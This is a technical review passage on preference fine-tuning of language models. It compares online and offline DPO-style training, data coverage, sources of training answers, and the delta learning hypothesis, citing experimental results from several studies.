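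The faulty policy gets the level of the rewards wrong, but Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that the problem remains even when a policy's implicit reward, including its level, is nearly correct on every answer in the data. This is because a small $\beta$ magnifies small errors. If the implicit reward of A and B is too low by 0.1 and $\beta=0.1$, their probabilities are multiplied by $e^{-1}$, which leaves them at 37 per cent of what they should be. The 63 per cent they lose can go to C.

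Reinforcement learning corrects this error because it samples from the policy, so the KL penalty on those samples becomes very large once the policy starts to write C. Song and colleagues showed that if the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the KL divergence of the resulting policy cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$. DPO has no such limit because it restrains the policy only on the answers in the dataset.

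They then tested whether this missing restraint matters in practice. Their method, HyPO, keeps the offline pairs and the DPO loss but adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled answers from the policy. When a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, HyPO ended at a KL divergence of 49, compared with 69 for DPO, and raised the win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent. Some of the harm from offline training therefore comes from drift on answers outside the data. PPO still achieved higher win rates on this task, so drift does not explain all of the harm.

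This problem is less severe in real language models than the three-answer example suggests. Similar answers share internal features, so training on A and B also changes the probability of C, sometimes in the right direction, though the loss doesn't guarantee this. Song and colleagues give an example in which DPO correctly raises the probability of the best answer even though the dataset doesn't contain it.

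Long answers add another difficulty because a policy may make a mistake early on and then build on it. If the answers in the data never contain that mistake, the policy can't learn from the pairs how to avoid it or recover from it. Zhao and colleagues warn that offline preference training can improve the ranking of curated answers while leaving such errors largely uncorrected.

The source of the data also matters because no model can represent every possible reward function. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO therefore learns an approximation that depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. If the pairs come from another model, the policy may become accurate on that model's typical answers at the expense of its own. The average reward can even fall below its level before training.

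### Coverage

Coverage describes how well the answers in the data represent those that the best attainable policy would give. A common measure compares the probability of each answer under the best policy, $\pi^*$, with its probability under the data source, $\mu$, and takes the largest ratio:

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

A larger $C$ means worse coverage. For one prompt with four kinds of answer, the calculation might look like this:

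| Answer | Data source | Best policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 1% | 60% | 60 |
| Correct but long-winded | 29% | 30% | 1.03 |
| Partly wrong | 40% | 9% | 0.23 |
| Wrong | 30% | 1% | 0.03 |

Here $C$ is 60. Out of 500 random pairs, about 10 contain the clear answer, while nearly half contain only wrong or partly wrong answers. Labellers spend most of their effort on comparisons that the best policy would rarely need.

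A single rare answer can determine the maximum, which makes it a crude measure. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead use the share of the better policy's answers that are at least $N$ times rarer under the other model. In the table, this share is 60 per cent for $N=10$ and zero for $N=100$. They proved that this share determines, up to constants, how much reward a model loses against the better policy when it samples $N$ answers and keeps the best one. A developer forming pairs can therefore offset poor coverage by taking many more samples, as long as the good answers are not too rare.

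Offline DPO needs more than coverage of the best policy. In the three-answer example, the optimal policy never gives answer C, so the dataset fully covers that policy, yet training can still go wrong. Song and colleagues proved that DPO and IPO need *global* coverage, in which the ratio stays bounded for every policy that training might produce. The data must include bad answers as well as good ones, so that training can lower the probability of the bad ones. Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs coverage only of the policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that some modified DPO losses need coverage of only a single policy, though most of these guarantees assume that the developer knows the distribution the data came from.

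### The same loss with fresh and fixed answers

The most careful test of what causes the gap comes from Google DeepMind. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, started from four public preference datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model relabelled every pair and stood in for human judgement throughout. (A preference model reads two answers together and predicts which one is better.)

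In the offline runs, a policy with 770 million parameters trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, a preference model of the same size trained on those pairs, then labelled new answers from the policy at every update. Both sets of runs used the IPO loss. The golden model compared the resulting policies' answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a baseline policy trained online on the golden model's labels.

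Tang and colleagues plotted win rate against the KL divergence from the starting model rather than the number of updates. In both online and offline runs, the win rate first rose and then fell, which is over-optimisation. The online policies generally did better at the same KL divergence, and their peak was higher on all four datasets, most clearly on summarisation and helpfulness. The offline runs did worse even though they were tuned over several learning rates, penalties and run lengths, while the online runs used one fixed setting. The comparison does not count the resources needed to generate and label answers, which only the online runs require.

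The advantage of online training is somewhat surprising here, because the online run received no extra judgements from the golden model. Its labels came from a model trained on the same pairs as the offline policy. In games or robotics, by contrast, an agent gets new information from its environment by acting.

### Five explanations for the gap

**Data coverage.** A wider range of answers seems to explain little of online training's advantage on most of the tasks tested. Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained another copy of the starting model on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences in the hardware. Training on them in random order did little better than training on the ordinary offline dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came much closer to the online result.

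The answers and labels were the same in both orders, so the benefit must have come from training on each answer when the policy was likely to give it. As the researchers shuffled the order more, performance stayed level at first and then dropped considerably. The tolerance for a little shuffling is encouraging for training in rounds, where each batch becomes slightly out of date before the next one replaces it.

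Offline training improved the starting model only slightly even when the answers were excellent. To test whether the original answers had been too poor, the researchers had the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, write both answers to every prompt, and they labelled the pairs with the golden model. The theory behind IPO predicts a policy better than the one that wrote the data, but it assumes that the data source gives every possible answer some probability. In practice, a finite dataset contains very few of the possible answers.

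Further tests varied the source of each answer in the pair. Pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the starting model, and a large difference in quality between the two answers did not make up for having neither come from that model. The original dataset was hard to beat, probably because the starting model had been fine-tuned on the same answers and wrote similar ones. A pair of excellent answers teaches the policy to choose between answers it does not yet write, but does not correct the mistakes it currently makes.

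*CroCo* (2026) found a similar result when it trained the 9-billion-parameter model EuroLLM with DPO on answers from another model, aya-3B. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often zero or slightly negative, whereas training EuroLLM on its own answers had helped in 10 of 14 settings. The aya-3B answers did have training value, since training on them had helped aya-3B itself in 11 of 14 settings. Answers from other models sometimes help, but their quality alone does not predict when they will.

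An offline policy is in effect a classifier of answer pairs, but Tang and colleagues found that policies that classified pairs more accurately did not write better answers. Offline policies ranked 60 to 70 per cent of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies stayed just under 50 per cent and wrote better answers. Even among the offline runs alone, accuracy and win rate were only weakly related.

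Offline training repeats the same pairs until the policy ranks them correctly, which it can do by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one becomes less likely by more. In online training, the answers change as the policy changes, so the policy trains little on any fixed set of pairs, but probability keeps moving towards the better answers among those it actually generates. A developer who selects a checkpoint by its ranking accuracy on the training pairs may therefore choose one that generates poor answers.

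DPO and IPO may be fragile offline because their contrastive loss compares two answers. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a simpler loss that only raises the probability of the better answer in each pair. Offline training still did worse than online training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it did as well or slightly better. With this loss, though, training on shuffled data from an online run matched the online result. How much the order of the data matters therefore depends partly on the loss, and a loss that never pushes down an answer's probability seems to tolerate old answers better.

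Larger policies, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, did better overall, but they still did better when trained online than offline. The gap narrowed slowly as the models grew. When the offline training used shuffled online data, the gap narrowed considerably faster on two of the three tasks tested, which suggests that the order of the data matters less for larger models. All of these models are small by present standards and belong to the older T5 family, so the gap may be a different size in current models.

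### The contribution of the reward model

Online training also usually differs from offline training by labelling answers with a separate reward model. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that using this model accounts for much of online training's advantage. They point out that sampling from the policy creates no new information about what people prefer. They also prove that, under ideal conditions, offline DPO and training through a reward model reach the same policy if the reward model can express exactly the same set of rewards as the policy.

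The experiments trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with the same DPO loss and settings in every run. The offline runs used human-labelled pairs. The other runs used one batch of the policy's own answers, 25 per prompt, from which a reward model selected the best and the worst. The paper calls this online DPO, but by the definitions used here it is a single round of batch training. It still beat offline training by about 10 to 12 points, and the gap stayed roughly constant when the researchers reduced the amount of human data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the result.

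One explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can therefore learn to judge from fewer examples, and further training then fits the policy to the reward model's scores. If so, training on the policy's own answers should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, an extra round of this training added about 1 point of win rate. It added nothing when the score was word overlap with a hidden human summary, which a judge cannot compute without in effect knowing that summary.

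These results support using a separate reward model, but the age of the answers still matters. Training on Tang and colleagues' shuffled dataset gave worse results than the online run, even though both used the same labels from the same preference model. Swamy and colleagues also ran a version in which the original pairs came from the fine-tuned model itself. In that version, training on one batch of the model's answers with reward-model labels did no better than offline DPO, so at least some of the earlier advantage probably came from the source of the answers. A further round of training on answers from the updated policy did help.

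### Why fresh answers can speed up learning

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically what a new round adds. Each round brings the policy closer to the best one, so its next answers cover the best policy better, and it then learns more from the same number of pairs.

They study a simplified policy that adjusts the starting model $\pi_0$ through $d$ features of the answer, such as its length or formality:

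$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\big)$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ lists the features and $\theta$ their weights. Learning means finding the best policy's weights $\theta^*$, which lie within a distance $R$ of the starting weights. Coverage here depends on how much the answers vary. If every answer in the data is equally formal, comparing them can't show whether people like formality. The coverage term $C$ is the smallest number for which the best policy's answers vary at most $C$ times as much as the data source's answers in every direction of the feature space. The theorems use the largest value of $C$ among all policies within distance $R$ of the best one.

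For learners that only have pairs from the starting model, Kim and colleagues proved a lower bound. In the worst case, no method can bring the error in the weights down to $\varepsilon$ with fewer than about $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. On-policy DPO, which samples a new batch from the latest policy in each round, needs far fewer if each batch is larger than a threshold of roughly $C$. The error then shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. The two totals, without constants and minor factors, are

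$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

At an error of 0.01, with $R$ set to 1 in the logarithm, the offline total is about 10,000 times the coverage term, while the corresponding part of the on-policy total is 4.6 times that term. This comparison overstates the practical saving because the on-policy total also includes the $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ term, which reflects the samples ordinarily needed for statistical precision. With $R=10$ and the same error, the formulas give 10 billion pairs offline and about 7 million on-policy if $C$ is a million, but 10 million and 1 million if $C$ is only 1,000. Fresh answers therefore reduce the number of pairs most when the starting model rarely gives the answers that matter.

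The proof follows the distance $r_k$ between the policy's weights and the best ones after round $k$. The square of the next distance is proportional to the coverage term at the present distance, divided by the batch size. For an illustration, take the paper's crude upper bound on coverage, $e^{2r}$, as if it were exact. Start at a distance of 5 and choose a batch size that halves the distance in the first round:

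| Round | Distance before | Coverage term | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,026 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 148 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 1.04 | 0.017 |

If all four batches came from the starting model instead, the final distance would be 1.25, and reaching 0.017 would take about 21,000 batches. A quarter of the batch size would not be enough to pass the threshold. The first round would end at a distance of 5, where it began, and no later round would do any better. By the fourth round coverage is nearly perfect, and only a larger batch could reduce the error much further. Kim and colleagues conclude that large batches are most useful early, when coverage is poor, and at the very end, when precision matters.

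### A sampler that needs two rounds

The same analysis led to a method that does not depend on the starting model's coverage. In each of two rounds, half of the data comes from the current policy. The other half comes from a fixed distribution over prompts and answers, computed before training using G-optimal design. This technique from experimental design chooses comparisons to minimise the largest remaining uncertainty about any answer.

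The fixed half ensures that the first round produces a policy with good coverage, and the second round uses that coverage to estimate the weights accurately. About $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs per round are enough, where $d$ is the number of features. The method is hard to apply directly to a real language model, because computing the design requires a known list of features and an optimisation over possible answers for every prompt. The experiments with language models did not include this sampler. Still, the result shows that a deliberately varied offline set can usefully complement the policy's own answers.

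### Assumptions and experiments

The theorems for on-policy DPO assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the labeller is the true source of those preferences. If a biased reward model supplied the labels, the policy would converge just as quickly to the biased preferences. The theorems also assume that the simplified policy can represent the best one and that each round minimises the DPO loss exactly. The best policy's answers must still vary in every feature direction, and coverage must worsen in a regular way with distance. A neural network trained for one pass with a small learning rate satisfies few of these conditions, so the rates indicate a mechanism but are not a sound basis for planning a budget.

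The experimental results are in the direction the theory predicts. Kim and colleagues trained a Pythia model of about a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with two new answers per prompt in each of five rounds. The offline comparison made five passes over the first round's pairs. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy win rate kept rising, while the offline win rate levelled off early and declined after the first pass. Because the same reward model labelled the answers in both cases, this is cleaner evidence for training on fresh answers than most comparisons offer.

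For general chat they used Llama 3 8B Instruct and measured the length-controlled win rate:

| Training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31.97 |
| Offline DPO, three passes over the first batch | 41.26 |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.83 |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.16 |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.44 |

Three passes over one batch produced more than two thirds of the improvement from three rounds, with a third of the generation and labelling. The three rounds gained a further 4.2 points, which is worthwhile. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two final models scored similarly, and the offline model was slightly ahead on some of them.

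Kim and colleagues keep the original reference model in every round because, as the earlier algebra showed, resetting it adds up the rewards. They also tested REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward directly and resets the reference. Its win rate peaked at 43.8 per cent in the third round and fell to 42.9 per cent by the fifth. A version that subtracts the reward already learned kept improving and reached 44.1 per cent. The differences are small, but they add some experimental support for keeping the reference fixed in long runs.

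### Two meanings of coverage

Tang and colleagues conclude that coverage alone cannot explain the gap, while Kim and colleagues base their explanation on it. Much of the conflict arises because they use "coverage" differently. Tang and colleagues use it for a property of the whole pool of answers, so shuffling the pool leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues mean the coverage of the policy that generates the next batch, which changes from round to round. Their theory concerns which answers a developer should collect, and a pool from a finished online run already contains the answers that an offline developer would lack.

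The theory still disagrees with the experimental result. In the simplified model, a learner that minimises the loss exactly on a pool of pairs gets the same result whatever order the pairs come in. The shuffled pool includes answers from the later, better policies, so it also has good coverage in Kim and colleagues' sense. The theory would therefore predict a good policy, but Tang and colleagues mostly got a poor one.

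The most likely explanation is that real training does not reach an exact minimum. A network of limited size, trained for a limited number of updates, cannot get every pair right. An online run uses those updates on answers the network currently gives, while a shuffled run uses many of them on answers it no longer gives or does not yet give. The shuffled-data gap narrows faster in larger models, which fits this explanation because a larger network comes closer to what the theory assumes. No experiment has yet tested the explanation directly, for instance by training models of several sizes on the shuffled pool until the loss stops falling.

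Their test with excellent answers has a related explanation. Data from a nearly optimal policy covers the best answers well, but not the mediocre ones that the starting model still gives. Song and colleagues found that DPO needs data that covers those mediocre answers too. A dataset for offline training should therefore contain both good answers for the policy to move towards and enough of its own answers to correct.

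## Choosing whose answers to train on

A developer who needs preference pairs can sample answers from the policy, take answers that other models wrote, or combine the two. Public datasets of other models' answers cost nothing to generate, while every new policy needs its own answers sampled and labelled afresh. Own answers usually teach more, but published experiments disagree about how much more, and for some models the order reverses. ("Own answers" here includes those of the starting model.)

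### How probable the good answers already are

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the value of training a model on its own answers depends on how often the starting model already gives good ones. They built tasks with a known true reward. In one, shorter answers scored higher, and the starting model almost never wrote the best answers. In another, the best answers were those closest to the dataset's average length, which the model wrote routinely.

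They trained on both tasks with PPO and varied how many answers the policy generated at a time, from 64 to 256, while always updating on 64. With smaller batches, the answers came from a more recent version of the policy. These fresher answers led to faster learning and a better final policy on the short-answer task but made almost no difference on the average-length task. The advantage grew in a harder version of the short-answer task, in which the preference data consisted mostly of artificially shortened answers and so looked little like the starting model's own.

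Pushing down bad answers also helped when the best answers were improbable under the starting model. Offline DPO did much better than supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone in those cases, and about equally well when the best answers were common. DPO on answers freshly sampled from the model being trained did best on the short-answer tasks, ahead of PPO and offline DPO. Tajwar and colleagues expect the best answers to be improbable in real preference training too, because labellers tend to favour longer answers than the starting model usually writes. In a test on general instructions with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, training on fresher answers again led to higher rewards.

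### Mode-seeking, with three answers

One explanation is that sampling from the policy and pushing down bad answers both make training *mode-seeking*. A mode is a peak of a distribution, and mode-seeking training quickly concentrates probability on a few good answers. *Mode-covering* training is meant to raise the probability of all the good answers at once.

Let $p$ be the current policy and $q$ the best one. In a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-probability of answer $y$, up to a constant shared by all answers, by

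$$\text{mode-covering: }\;\eta\,\big(q(y)-p(y)\big)\qquad\quad \text{mode-seeking: }\;\eta\,p(y)\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

Suppose answers A and B are equally good and C is poor. Three steps with $\eta=1$ give the following:

| Answer | Start | Best policy | Mode-covering | Mode-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 30% | 45% | 50% | 66% |
| B (good) | 5% | 45% | 21% | 9% |
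| C (poor) | 65% | 10% | 29% | 24% |

The mode-covering step changes each answer's probability according to its distance from the target, so it raises B the most. The mode-seeking step multiplies each change by the answer's current probability. It takes more probability from C and gives most of it to A, which overshoots its final share. Both rules would eventually reach the best policy, but real runs stop early. At that point, the mode-seeking policy gives a good answer 76 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the mode-covering policy.

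Supervised training on good answers from a fixed set is mode-covering, while reinforcement learning on the model's own answers is mode-seeking. Offline DPO matches neither exactly, but it behaves more like the mode-seeking method because the probability it removes from rejected answers goes disproportionately to answers the policy already favours.

Answer B is as good as A, but a policy trained on its own answers learns little about B because it rarely gives it. If only 0.1 per cent of the policy's answers were good, two samples per prompt would include a good one for about one prompt in 500, and training would mostly teach the policy to choose between bad answers. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that, in practice, sampling from the policy requires preference data with broader coverage than the starting model.

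### Two rounds in every order

That limit seems to matter for some real models. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) started from three models in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*. Meta had already put Llama 3 8B Instruct through preference training. Zephyr 7B had only had supervised fine-tuning, as had Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that the researchers fine-tuned themselves.

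Other models' answers came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 61,000 pairs written by many different models. For own answers, the policy wrote two new answers to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds of pair, so the labeller was the same throughout. Each model then went through two rounds of DPO in all four possible orders. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark:

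| Answers in round 1, then round 2 | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Others' | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Others', others' | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Others', own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, others' | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama 3 gained 9.5 points from training on its own answers and 3.1 from training on others'. Zephyr gained more from others' answers (12.7 points) than from its own (5.6). Phi-2 gained almost nothing from others' answers and lost 1.6 points after training on its own.

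After Zephyr had trained for one round on other models' answers, a second round on other models' answers added only 3.0 points, while a second round on its own answers added 12.5. A policy that began with its own answers never caught up.

Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the *preference injection* stage, the policy rarely writes the kind of answer the judge prefers, and training requires varied answers. In the *preference fine-tuning* stage, the policy already writes fairly good answers, and training requires high-quality ones. By this account, Llama 3 was in the second stage from the start, Phi-2 never reached it, and Zephyr reached it after one round of training on UltraFeedback.

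To separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of who wrote the answers, the researchers trained Zephyr on answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct. These were better than UltraFeedback's, winning 59 per cent of comparisons against its chosen answers, but the two answers in each pair were more alike. In the first round, training on them raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, about as much as training on its own answers and less than half as much as training on UltraFeedback. In the second round, after a first round on UltraFeedback, training on them raised the score by 8.6 points.

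So high quality was not enough at the beginning, and it was not the only thing that mattered later. In the second round, training on Zephyr's own answers still gave 4 points more than training on Llama 3's. This fits the earlier evidence that a policy benefits from having its own mistakes corrected.

The evidence for variety is weaker. Sun and colleagues measured it by the difference in log-probability between the two answers in a pair, which is a poor measure of variety across the dataset. Tajwar and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why dissimilar answers help. In their runs, DPO raised the probability of the chosen answers when Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback, which often pairs a strong model's answer with a weaker model's. It lowered the probability of both answers when the small Pythia model trained on pairs of similar samples. But the two models also differed in size.

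There are other reasons to be cautious about the experiment. With 805 prompts, a win rate of 5 per cent has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so most of the differences for Phi-2 could be due to chance. The own-answer runs used only two samples per prompt, which made them weaker than they could have been. Training on others' answers more than doubled the average length of Zephyr's answers, and length control may not remove all of that effect. Even so, the 14-point gap between Zephyr's best order and training on its own answers in both rounds is hard to dismiss.

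The results also seem to contradict Tajwar and colleagues, who found a model's own answers most useful when good answers were improbable. Most of the conflict arises because the two groups made different comparisons. Tajwar and colleagues varied how recently the model had generated its answers, on tasks where sampling could still find better ones. Sun and colleagues compared the model's own answers with those of other, often stronger models. A model's own answers are very useful when good ones are uncommon but still appear in the samples, and much less useful when good ones almost never appear.

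### Predicting the better source before training

Sun and colleagues also devised a check that needs no training, which they call boundary measurement. For each prompt it takes two answers from the policy and two from the other source. The judge compares each own answer with each of the others, which makes four comparisons. The score is the share that the own answers win. Above 0.5, the check recommends own answers; below 0.5, the other source. (The paper prints the formula with the other source's wins on top, but its algorithm and reported scores only agree if the own answers' wins go there.)

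The reasoning starts from an ideal distribution over answers, in which the ratio of two answers' probabilities equals the odds that the judge prefers one to the other. The source whose answers the judge prefers more often therefore approximates that ideal better. The check used 2,000 prompts, and Sun and colleagues estimate that it took 3.2 per cent of the computation needed for one pass of DPO training.

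At the start, Llama 3 scored 0.62, Zephyr 0.40 and Phi-2 0.23. Zephyr's score rose to 0.66 after a round of training on others' answers, which matches the change in which answers helped it. Across these three models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B, choosing by score gave the better source in 14 of 15 cases. However, many of the differences between sources were below 2 points, and in one case both sources made the model worse.

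The score was wrong for Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers. Zephyr's score of 0.58 favoured training on its own answers again, but that gained only 5.5 points, while training on others' answers gained 8.5. PairRM's labels may have been part of the problem, because when GPT-4 judged with length controlled, Zephyr's answers won only 46 per cent of comparisons with UltraFeedback's chosen answers. The score also failed with SLiC-HF, a different contrastive loss. Llama 3 scored 0.66 after training on others' answers, but training on its own answers then cut its win rate from 28.9 to 12.7 per cent.

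The check measures only which answers the judge likes, although the early stage needs variety according to the theory it came with. Llama 3's answers would almost certainly have beaten Zephyr's in the check, yet they helped Zephyr no more than its own answers did. The check is therefore more useful for ruling out a clearly worse source than for choosing among several better ones.

### Mixing the two sources

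*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) found that the better source of answers depends on the task as well as the model. Li and Khashabi trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, once with the dataset's answers and once with the model's own, and used a large reward model to label both. Compared with the dataset's answers, the model's own gave win rates 5.7 points higher on mathematics prompts and 7.0 points higher on coding, but 2.9 points lower on creative writing and 3.3 points lower on personal recommendations. Differences in answer length did not explain the pattern.

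One plausible reason is that a creative prompt has many good answers and a single model tends to write similar ones, while UltraFeedback's answers come from a pool of models. The open-ended results are weaker evidence than the others because dividing 805 benchmark prompts into categories leaves few in each.

The remedy was to draw from the two sources with equal probability, keeping the total number of pairs the same. It beat either source alone in every comparison:

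| Starting model and prompts | Others' answers | Own answers | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, UltraFeedback | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, HelpSteer2 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The abstract gives an average improvement of 6.03 points over the single sources. That figure matches the Tülu 3 runs alone, and the same calculation for Llama 3.1 gives 3.0 points. The mixture also outperformed HyPO by 1.5 to 2.9 points. HyPO, Song and colleagues' method, adds a KL penalty on fresh answers, while the mixture needs no change to the loss.

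These numbers do not fit well with those of Sun and colleagues. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are closely related, both groups used UltraFeedback prompts, and both models started at about 24.5. Training on the model's own answers then added 9.5 points in one project and 2.9 in the other. The labellers and other settings differed, and evidently such details can matter more than the choice of source, so a developer can't rely on another group's results to pick the best source for a new model.

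Many languages have no large preference dataset to mix in, so training on the model's own answers is the practical choice. *CroCo* sampled 64 answers to each prompt from EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B in seven European languages, including English. It scored them with a reward model whose preference training was entirely in English, then paired the best answer with one that scored about two standard deviations below the mean. Joint DPO on all seven languages changed aya-3B's benchmark averages by between $-0.5$ and $+0.6$ points, whereas supervised fine-tuning on translated answers lowered them by 3.8 to 11.3 points.

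On open-ended prompts, the DPO-trained aya-3B beat its starting version in 55 to 66 per cent of comparisons, though a second judge was less favourable. Most of the benefit disappeared when another model supplied the training answers. Generating new answers during training worked no better than using a fixed set.

### The gap between the two answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the gap in quality between the two answers in a pair matters more than the absolute quality of either. If so, a model could improve by learning to prefer a weak answer to a weaker one, even if it already writes better answers than both.

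In a small experiment, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer before further training. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, because the policy learned to add more headings and went far beyond the number in the examples. Reversing the preferences lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs in which both answers had three headings left it close to 5.9.

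The main experiment started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3. For each of the 271,000 prompts in Tülu 3's preference dataset, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct wrote the chosen answer and Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct wrote the rejected one. The larger model's answer always counted as better, so nobody judged the answers. Training on these pairs raised the 8B model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 pairs, which used answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels, gave 63.0. The 3B model that wrote the chosen answers averages 57.5.

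Labelling by model size agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5 per cent of pairs. Relabelling every pair with GPT-4o gave a score of 62.9, no better than the size-based labels. The recipe also raised OLMo 2 7B SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 using its original preference data.

Geng and colleagues then trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The chosen answers needed to be roughly as good as the policy's own, but making them better helped little. Training on pairs that preferred the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model left the policy worse than before. Both answers in these pairs were far better than anything the policy wrote, so making the rejected one less likely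 may have discouraged good behaviour.

A simplified proof suggests why weak pairs can work. Let models be classifiers, each represented by a direction in space, and measure a model's quality by the cosine of its angle to the ideal direction. Let the student's quality be $\alpha_0$ and those of the models that supply the chosen and rejected labels $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$. Training moves the student towards the better supplier and away from the worse one, and with suitable training settings it improves if

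$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,e$$

where $e$ measures how far the difference between the suppliers points along the student's existing errors. Take a student at 0.6 and suppliers at 0.3 and 0.1. The left side is 0.128, so the student improves as long as $e$ stays below 0.21, although both suppliers are much worse than it is. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular and $e$ is close to zero.

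There is still a case for training on the policy's own answers. Tang and colleagues found that a large quality gap did not compensate when neither answer came from the starting model. The Tülu 3 result suggests the opposite, but the two studies used different losses, model families and measures of success. Geng and colleagues' main comparison was with the Tülu 3 dataset, so it doesn't settle whether ranked pairs of the policy's own answers would have done even better. They did test one combination, training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, a small gain for a model that had already had extensive preference training.

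### Shortcuts from a fixed pair of models

The proof assumes errors that point in unrelated directions, but two particular models differ in steady habits as well as in quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, published in October, work out what such habits do. If the chosen model uses some feature of style in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, then guessing the label from that feature alone succeeds with probability

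$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bold text in 80 per cent of its answers and the smaller one in 20 per cent, guessing from the bold text which model wrote an answer is right 80 per cent of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't make this shortcut less reliable. Using many models and having a judge choose between their answers does, because answers from a model with a given habit are then sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected.

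The test used OLMo 2 1B SFT and the preference dataset made for it, which contains answers from many models ranked by an AI judge. Training on the original pairs raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Replacing the answers with those of just two models, one larger and one smaller, changed the score by a mean of $-0.14$ points across five such pairs of models, with results between $-0.88$ and $+0.67$. Six other models, from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did worse when trained to prefer Qwen3 4B's answers over Qwen3 0.6B's than when trained on the original data, and three of them ended below their starting level.

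Some shortcuts were easy to find. The larger Qwen3 model gave the longer answer in 82 per cent of pairs. The two OLMo 2 pairs had no such length difference, but a simple classifier using only formatting could still distinguish chosen from rejected answers well on school mathematics problems. During training, single-pair policies ranked their pairs correctly far more often than policies trained on the original data, without a matching rise in benchmark scores. They were also sensitive to the learning rate. A rate of $10^{-6}$ often did serious damage, and a tenth of that frequently gave the best results.

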